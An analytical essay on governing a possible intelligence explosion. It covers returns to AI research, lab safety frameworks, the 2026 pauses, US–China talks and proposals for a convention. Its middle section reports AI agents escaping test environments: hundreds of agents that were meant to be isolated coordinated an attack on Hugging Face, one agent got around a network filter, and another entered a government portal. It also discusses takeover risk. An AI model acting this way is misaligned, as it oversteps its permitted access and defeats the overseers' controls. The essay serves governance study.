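# Decision-making proposals for an intelligence explosion, and how to test them

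## What is an intelligence explosion, and what decisions would it force?

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought this would unquestionably follow, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes among the possible outcomes a process whose gains quickly fizzle out. Whether the gains would continue matters more than it used to, because the leading AI companies are now trying to automate their own research, and AI systems already write most of their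 code.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how the process could start. The research team includes academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into an AI system. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can start using an improved AI system to develop the next one almost at once.

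### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has an AI system that does research as well as its best staff and costs about as much to run as present systems do. The company can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. If the 500,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten either way, the estimate could be anything from 2 million to 200 million.

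This workforce then looks for better software. Some improvements let the same system run on less computing power, so the company can run more copies. Others make each copy more capable. Either way, the workforce can do more without new chips or employees, and this stronger workforce builds the next system.

Older technologies had loops of this kind too. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But people did most of the work in those loops, and their number did not grow when the chips improved. As AI takes over more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that produces the next one.

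### Returns to research effort

Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress. Economists measure the net effect with the returns to research effort, written r, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If r is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles software quality, so the next workforce grows by less than the last one did and progress fades. If r equals 1, the growing workforce offsets the growing difficulty and progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each round of the loop goes faster than the one before, for as long as r stays above 1.

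The equation behind this is short. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all of the research, E is proportional to A, because better software means more or better AI researchers. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, and since r is λ divided by β, only if r is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Acceleration starts at 1 on his definition as well, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

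Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the previous one. A doubling now takes about 4.5 months, so the first nine after full automation would take 17 months in total, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today. This is Chan and colleagues' headline result. At that pace, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

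This evidence is weaker than its precision suggests. The 90% intervals around Ho and Whitfill's estimates are wide, and two of the three extend well below 1 (one as low as 0.38), so the same data are compatible with no explosion. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make the true r lower. Other omissions have the opposite effect. For instance, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a system after its main training.

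The average λ of 1.40 is odd because economists normally keep λ at or below 1 in this model, since researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same makes a modest difference, with the tenfold rise taking about 23 months instead of 17. A bigger worry is that the original calculation, if continued indefinitely, reaches infinite software quality after about 19 months. This is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, and nobody knows whether it fails before or after the tenfold mark.

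### Frictions

Chan and colleagues list four frictions. One is diminishing returns, which r already includes. The 17-month figure leaves out the other three.

The supply of computing power and data could limit an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. They might be enough if small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale. It is unclear from the available data which is the case. The supply of internet text for training will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, although AI systems now learn a good deal of mathematics and programming by checking their own attempts.

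Tasks that are hard to automate would also slow an intelligence explosion, because a nearly automated process still has to wait for people to do the rest. One theoretical model suggests that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome this, but there is no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

The last friction is waiting time, which is where the tenfold estimate seems weakest. Training a leading system can take three months or more, but in the calculation above, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days. Progress could keep to that schedule only if most of it came from upgrading existing systems, or if training became far shorter. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time. He argues that if this time has a fixed minimum, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement per round. Growth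 could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough to cause the problems below.

Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion but is probably approaching that point. In early 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) put the chance that an AI-driven software loop would produce accelerating progress at roughly even. The evidence is thin, and about even odds still seem reasonable. The tenfold figure is best treated as a scenario to plan for.

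### Why speed is the difficulty

Suppose a government takes three months to respond to a new AI capability, which would be quick for legislation. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, it would make 30 months of progress at today's rate before the response took effect. During the two years it might take to negotiate a treaty, AI would make twenty years of progress by the same measure.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

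An intelligence explosion would make decisions harder because technological change would speed up while people would still think and persuade each other at the same rate, and legislatures would keep their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help the people in charge make up some of the difference, but only if those people trust them and are allowed to use them.

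### The decisions

Faster AI research would not stay inside AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI able to stand in for human researchers would bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, even without a software feedback loop. Together with the choices inside AI companies that concern Chan and colleagues, this produces a long agenda:

- Whether to train the next system, use it inside the company, release it or pause. This choice returns with every generation of AI, at shorter and shorter intervals.
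- Who gets access to the most capable systems. It could be a few company heads, one government or the general public, and the answer affects whether anyone can hold the users to account.
- How to control new weapons, such as engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones, which may be cheap to build well before there is a defence.
- Who commands an automated army or police force. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and machines built to obey would remove that check.
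- What protection AI systems should have if they turn out to be digital minds with interests of their own. Giving each copy a vote, for example, would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest.
- Who may claim resources in space, where a country or company with a brief technological lead could take enough to make the lead permanent.

Several of these could end in lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse. The items may not arrive together, though. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) doubts that superhuman intelligence would quickly produce new physical technology, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In his simulations, an agent searches for discoveries by testing hypotheses. Even an agent that chooses hypotheses perfectly needs 902 units of time to finish in a physical setting,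 against 9.4 in a digital one. The gap mostly follows from his starting assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long and that intelligence cannot shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to replace many experiments with simulations and to design the remaining ones much better.

Still, Luuk's point suggests that decisions about AI research and cyber weapons would come early, since both are digital, and decisions about drone armies or asteroids would come later. He also finds that compulsory authorisation steps take away much of a fast agent's advantage. In the digital setting, they cut a highly capable agent's lead over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Requiring a human signature can therefore slow a fast agent substantially, if the requirement is already in place.

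### What can wait for better AI

One appealing response to this list is that the only problem that needs work now is alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend. On this view, if superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) does not pursue those goals, people will lose control and the other questions will never come up. If it does, people can ask it what to do about space law.

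MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. Searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing today for nanotechnology or for techniques that reshape human preferences, which would probably come late. But some problems would arise before AI could help solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company, and that group would then control any superintelligence built afterwards.

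Other problems arise late but have to be settled early, because new institutions and treaties take years to negotiate and whoever holds office when the explosion begins will probably hold it throughout. One example is an agreement to share power, made before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. The argument therefore depends on uncertainty about the outcome. A country that puts its own chances at 90% will not settle for half, so a deal gets harder to reach as one side pulls ahead.

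Sometimes the right early decision is to postpone a later one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave decisions about interstellar settlement open until better advice is available. Countries would have to reach this agreement before the first launch.

Greg Colbourn made the sharpest criticism of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in its forum thread. He argued that nobody has shown that people can align or control superintelligence even in principle, that AI takeover is therefore the default outcome, and that the other challenges arise only in the unlikely case that people stay in charge. He thought the world first needs an enforced global moratorium. Moorhouse replied that a problem can undermine all the others without deserving all the effort. Someone who puts the chance of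 takeover at 60% should value work against takeover 60 times as much as someone who puts it at 1%, but should value the remaining work only about 60% less, since people keep control in 40% of cases instead of 99%. Colbourn was not persuaded. He put the chance of takeover at about 90% and said that if the only way to avoid it is to stop building, the other preparations are redundant.

The dispute depends on how likely takeover is, which the thread did not settle. Colbourn's objection puts the first item on the list far ahead of the others, but a moratorium would still require a way of deciding, because someone has to adopt it, enforce it and eventually judge whether it can end. His warning about timing is harder to answer. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous threshold lies, and by the time anyone has confirmed that AI has crossed it, it may be too late to act.

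### Procedures and rules

People can prepare for such decisions in two ways. One is to write a substantive rule, which makes the choice in advance. For example, a rule could forbid a company to let AI systems train their successors unless outside inspectors have approved its safeguards. The other is to set up a decision procedure, which fixes how the choice will be made. Under one such procedure, when inspectors report that AI does most of a company's research, a panel of nine would meet within a week and decide by at least six votes whether training may continue.

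A rule applies without a meeting, so it can take effect on time even if AI progress is ten times faster. But the people who write it have to guess years ahead what the systems will be like, and a bad guess stays in force until someone changes it. A procedure lets people use what they have learned by then, including advice from better AI. It still requires an early choice about who gets a vote, because a company or country that already has a commanding lead will see little reason to share votes. A procedure also takes time. At ten times today's pace, a month of deliberation allows ten months of progress at today's rate unless development stops, which is why the proposal for a convention includes a pause.

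## How are such decisions made today?

The company that builds a leading AI system also decides whether to keep training it, use it, release it or stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. Any new decision procedure would have to improve on this arrangement. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environments more than once. These incidents and the companies' responses provide some evidence of how well the current arrangement works.

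### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its systems for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a system reaches High, OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before release. If it reaches Critical, which for AI research means full automation, OpenAI also has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

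A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision. Company leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can act without waiting for their advice. Urgent cases can go on a fast track, but that track has no deadline.

Under these rules, only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. According to the foundation, Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and its members include Paul Christiano, who used to work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Directors also have some protection from commercial pressure. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure,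 their attorneys general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important concession in the agreements, because it bars directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests in these decisions.

One person can decide alone, so the procedure can be very fast. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the rules, judges whether it has met them, and can change them by the same process. OpenAI can also relax the rules if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

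OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any of its systems reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached that level in hacking. OpenAI had promised in August to rewrite the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But in late October, when OpenAI released another model at the Critical level, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still took its definition of Critical from the April 2025 version.

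There is even some doubt about who does the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the development and release of its systems if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would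 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from its models. Its policy page lists three later revisions (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, from April, states explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The policy used to require a pause under stated conditions, but pausing is now mostly optional.

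How much this changed is debatable. Anthropic wrote the pledge and could withdraw it, so it was never as firm as it sounded. But it set in advance the conditions for stopping, and employees or journalists could have pointed to it if Anthropic had carried on despite them. The new version leaves more to the judgement of the people in charge, who would be under competitive pressure to continue.

Version 3.2 partly compensates for this with more outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, can now ask for an external review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These powers help the trust find out about problems but do not allow it to stop a training run.

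In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That was sensible at the time, but if progress were ten times faster, six months between tests would allow as much progress as five years does today.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according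 to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI then stopped running its leading models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be at the Critical level in hacking. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced a wider, two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the models it meant to release next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

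The next escape came on 20 September. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent in training had got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, by 25 September, had paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to a series of incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, rather than to this escape.

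In a separate case, an agent entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until 10 September.

The table shows the delays, with the equivalent progress at today's rate if AI were advancing ten times faster.

| Case | Interval | Days | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | End of attack to Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 3 | 1 month |
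| | End of attack to OpenAI tracing it, 20 July | 7 | 10 weeks |
| | End of attack to announcement of the training pause, 18 August | 36 | 1 year |
| | End of attack to OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | 44 | 14 months |
| Astra's hacking ability | First warning, 7 August, to formal finding, 1 September | 25 | 8 months |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | Incident to report of the wider pause, 25 September | 5 at most | 7 weeks |
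| Medicare portal, 18 June | Entry to notification of the government, 10 September | 84 | 2 years 4 months |

These cases are rough natural experiments. The August pause had two causes, the attack and the warning about Astra. OpenAI must have decided on the pause some time before announcing it, so the 36 days are an upper limit on how long the decision took. The September figure may be lower because OpenAI had learned to decide faster, but that incident was also easier to trace, because it happened in a training run that OpenAI was watching.

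Stopping the machines takes almost no time by comparison. After the July attack, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. By November, OpenAI could cut off the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It took weeks to find out what had happened, decide what it meant for the rest of the company's work and tell people outside. A new decision procedure would save time mainly on these steps.

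Two other pauses are harder to date because only their announcement dates are public. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a long account of its safety procedures published on 18 November, mentions in a single clause that the company held this model back.

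### Who decided

The published accounts give much more detail about what OpenAI paused than about how it decided to. Under the framework, each pause was up to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. The advisory group could recommend a different course, and the board could impose one. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that work would stay on hold for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. OpenAI set those requirements and judged when it had met them.

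Under the framework, a Critical finding halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Work on Astra that met the new security standards continued in August, and OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after the formal finding, which the rules allowed. OpenAI had said that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's hacking ability before release. They could advise, but the framework gives them no veto.

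OpenAI has since required a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The November account is less strict about checking the reviewers' decisions, which "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations and includes a procedure for reporting serious safety incidents to outsiders.

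In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from that month to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) that no incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". More than 100 employees are moving to safety work in the meantime.

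This is the best evidence that a company can slow down before something goes wrong. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by more than 8% that day, so investors did not seem to mind, although one day's trading is weak evidence. But the delay was voluntary, and the company could end it. Negotiating rules that bind its competitors would also take much longer than the six-week delay.

### What governments have agreed

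On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee on each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

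The accord might still help. If every company has an auditor and a responsible committee, people will already be in place to help carry out a later law or convention. However, the accord does not create a body that can order a company to stop. Amodei welcomed it but said the main problem with voluntary commitments is that a single company breaking its commitment can be enough to put the public at risk. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports this as part of his case for legislation.

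The United States and China have agreed on even less. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet listing both does not define an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is also unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other.

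This omission matters because the cases above confused even the companies involved. OpenAI took a week to establish that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a similar attack hit a Chinese company, American officials would first have to learn of it and then decide whether it was serious enough to report. A channel could then help prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives neither government a say in what happens next.

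Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

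An oral understanding between two leaders has some value because their officials learn what the leaders want, but it doesn't define what counts as human involvement. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is in a sense involved. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He also thought there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

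### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei has made the most detailed case for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with much the same access as its employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together. His third proposal was for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic adopted the first proposal without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

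Embedded evaluators could shorten the delays in the table, because outsiders would no longer have to wait for a company to publish its findings, but they would not change who decides. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation to do that. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they train a model as well as before they release it. Government-approved tests and audits could then block an unsafe model, and companies could not move on to more capable systems until their safeguards met a set standard (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*).

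His most specific idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. However fast the AI worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of AI a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Each generation could still be a large improvement, and companies would argue about which models count as new. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year.

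Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that American companies keep a lead and can use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. This plan is coherent, but the amount of caution then depends on the size of the lead, which no law can guarantee.

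Some members of Congress think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also cites safety experts who argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

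Trump uses the competition with China to argue for lighter rules. At the Shenzhen summit he described superintelligence as "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch, and he has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports talks with other countries as long as they do not move towards global governance. Beijing has also agreed to talk about the risks, but not to slow down. The two governments use different names for their talks. The Chinese statement after the September summit called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although the White House had announced that both sides would say "super intelligence".

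Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, suggested in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay shows that companies sometimes restrain themselves, but it does not address the worry behind Anthropic's change of policy, that a careful company loses ground to the others. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded less confident in November. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that researchers would have to leave their default path.

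OpenAI's position has moved towards Amodei's. Hours after his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman cited the September pause, which they said had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards, and shared limits would remove some of this uncertainty.

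But the limits need a common measure. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Altman and Brockman write that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but they do not propose a procedure for doing so.

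## What is the proposal for a convention?

A convention is one way for society to decide how far superintelligence may go, as Altman and Brockman want it to. Delegates would meet for a limited time to agree on rules for the intelligence explosion. The researcher Lukas Finnveden sketched the idea in January 2024, and the philosopher William MacAskill developed his own version two years later. Finnveden had discussed the idea with MacAskill, but their versions differ on nearly every point of design.

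### Finnveden's version

Finnveden sketches the proposal in a few lines of Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a long list of research projects on governing a period of explosive growth. (Forethought is a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence.) Countries would be expected to call "a grand constitutional convention" once AI reached some level of capability, which he leaves open. The convention's members would decide how to go through the rest of the intelligence explosion and what to do afterwards.

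He then gives examples of how the details could be filled in. The first round could last a year and involve a thousand people, sampled from nations in proportion to population. They could use approval voting, in which each member votes for every option they find acceptable.

On that basis the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would have around 40 seats. Finnveden does not settle who would fill them. If the organisers chose people at random, the convention would resemble a citizens' assembly, and the 40 Americans would disagree with one another. If governments sent representatives, it would be closer to ordinary diplomacy, and the 40 would probably vote as a block.

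The sketch does not include a pause. A year-long meeting would badly need one, since at ten times today's pace AI would make ten years of progress during it. Finnveden notes that the convention would work much better if countries could verify that they were all slowing down, and that nobody yet knows how to do this well. He offers the idea for others to evaluate and asks, among other things, whether partial support would make things worse, as it might if only the more careful countries slowed down.

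### MacAskill's version

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, gives the United States the central role. It would promise in advance to pause the development of the most capable AI systems for one month once a panel of leading experts decided that the intelligence explosion had begun. The panel would use AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would hold the convention during the pause.

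Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and refrained from aggression, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). MacAskill mainly has in mind China and some European countries. The delegates would give input, but he thinks the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", because he doubts it would accept anything else. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, which countries could join partly as a reward for allying against the Axis powers, although the Americans wrote almost all of the Charter. He thinks the UN nearly achieved meaningful global governance.

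During the month, the delegates would draft a series of treaties. Forethought's text of the proposal lists these subjects as illustrations:

- limits on further AI development, possibly through indirect means such as limits on energy use
- how much to invest in AI safety
- whether many people or only a few should have superintelligence, and what safeguards a system needs before anyone deploys it
- resources on Earth that become newly valuable, such as deuterium in the oceans for fusion power and ocean surface for solar power
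- resources in space, including solar power
- new weapons of mass destruction and other disruptive technology, such as very advanced persuasion or surveillance
- how to protect democracy once machines can replace human workers, soldiers and police
- how people keep economic power once their labour is obsolete
- the rights of digital beings, and which types of AI system people may create
- issues that nobody has thought of yet.

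The table compares the two versions.

| | Finnveden's version | MacAskill's version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unspecified level of AI capability | A finding by an expert panel |
| Length | A first round of a year | One month, with the option to extend |
| Membership | 1,000 people, in proportion to national populations | The United States and delegates of countries that verifiably pause |
| Powers | Members decide, by approval voting | Delegates advise, and the United States probably decides |
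| AI development meanwhile | Not specified | Paused |
| Output | A plan for the rest of the intelligence explosion and what follows | Draft treaties on about ten subjects |

Finnveden's convention would have a much better claim to speak for humanity, but it is easier to imagine a US president agreeing to MacAskill's. Most of the published argument is about MacAskill's version.

### Why hold a convention at that moment?

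AI progress speeds up gradually, so there may never be an obvious day on which to act. An announcement that the intelligence explosion has begun would create one. MacAskill expects that this would help politicians act and give civil society something to rally around. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 offer some support for his view, because they followed incidents or a warning about a particular model, but Anthropic's delay in November followed neither.

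He also thinks that a month of deliberation would be worth more then than it is now, because delegates would have better AI to advise them and a clearer idea of what was coming, and more political leaders would take the subject seriously. In an interview recorded on 6 February 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, he added that researchers would by then have the generation of AI just before the most dangerous one, and that studying it would teach them the most about how to make its successor safe.

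In the same interview he opposed a pause today in training new systems. He argued that companies now behind, including less scrupulous ones, would catch up, and that everyone could keep stockpiling chips. If someone then broke the pause, the extra computing power would make the intelligence explosion faster than it would have been without a pause. He sees more promise in slowing the growth of computing power.

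This argument is in tension with another advantage he claims for the convention, that delegates could extend the pause if a month proved too short. Chips would also pile up during a year's extension, and laggards could catch up unless they had stopped too. His plan does require the other participants to stop verifiably. But if governments could verify that, the objection that laggards would catch up during an earlier pause would also be much weaker. The remaining reason to wait is to get better AI advice and better evidence.

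Instead of a longer pause, delegates could postpone particular moments of lock-in, for instance by temporarily forbidding anyone to claim resources in space. This fits MacAskill's wider view of how to prepare for superintelligence. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes his analogy with the US Constitutional Convention. The idea is to lock in a way of deliberating that leaves room for experiment, without locking in a particular outcome.

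Finally, he argues that the plan would give people something to prepare for. If think tanks knew that delegates would one day have to draft a treaty on digital minds, they would have more reason to write a good draft beforehand. I think this is right in principle, but the convention would begin at a trigger rather than on a fixed date, so a think tank would not know whether it had one year or ten. It would also write a draft only if it believed that the United States would keep its promise.

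MacAskill wants the trigger to come before there is a serious risk of AI takeover, and before one country is so far ahead that threats from the others no longer work. He also wants it late enough that leaders can see the explosion coming and AI can help them deliberate. These conditions may conflict, because AI that can help with ten treaties at once may already be dangerous. He does not show that any moment meets all of them, and finding one would be the panel's hardest task.

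### Is there enough of a plan?

MacAskill raised most of the published objections himself. His post on the Effective Altruism Forum received one comment, so critics have hardly tested the idea.

One objection is that the plan is only a sketch. He notes that a global federation to prevent another world war probably seemed like an excellent plan in the 1910s too, but the League of Nations and the UN both turned out to be fairly weak. He replies that conditions are better now, since the Western powers are close allies, are together much stronger than any rival, and distrust China less than they distrusted the Soviet Union after 1945. He adds that narrower treaties have done much better than the League or the UN. His examples are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization.

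These examples show that binding agreements are possible, but they don't supply the missing details. Three of the four deal with a single problem, and the fourth, a broad trade agreement, took more than seven years to negotiate. At the end of the month, delegates would have only draft treaties, which bind nobody until governments ratify them. MacAskill does not explain what would happen to AI development in the meantime. In the abstract of his note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he concedes that it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work. The objection stands, but it is a reason to finish the design, and governments currently have even less of a plan.

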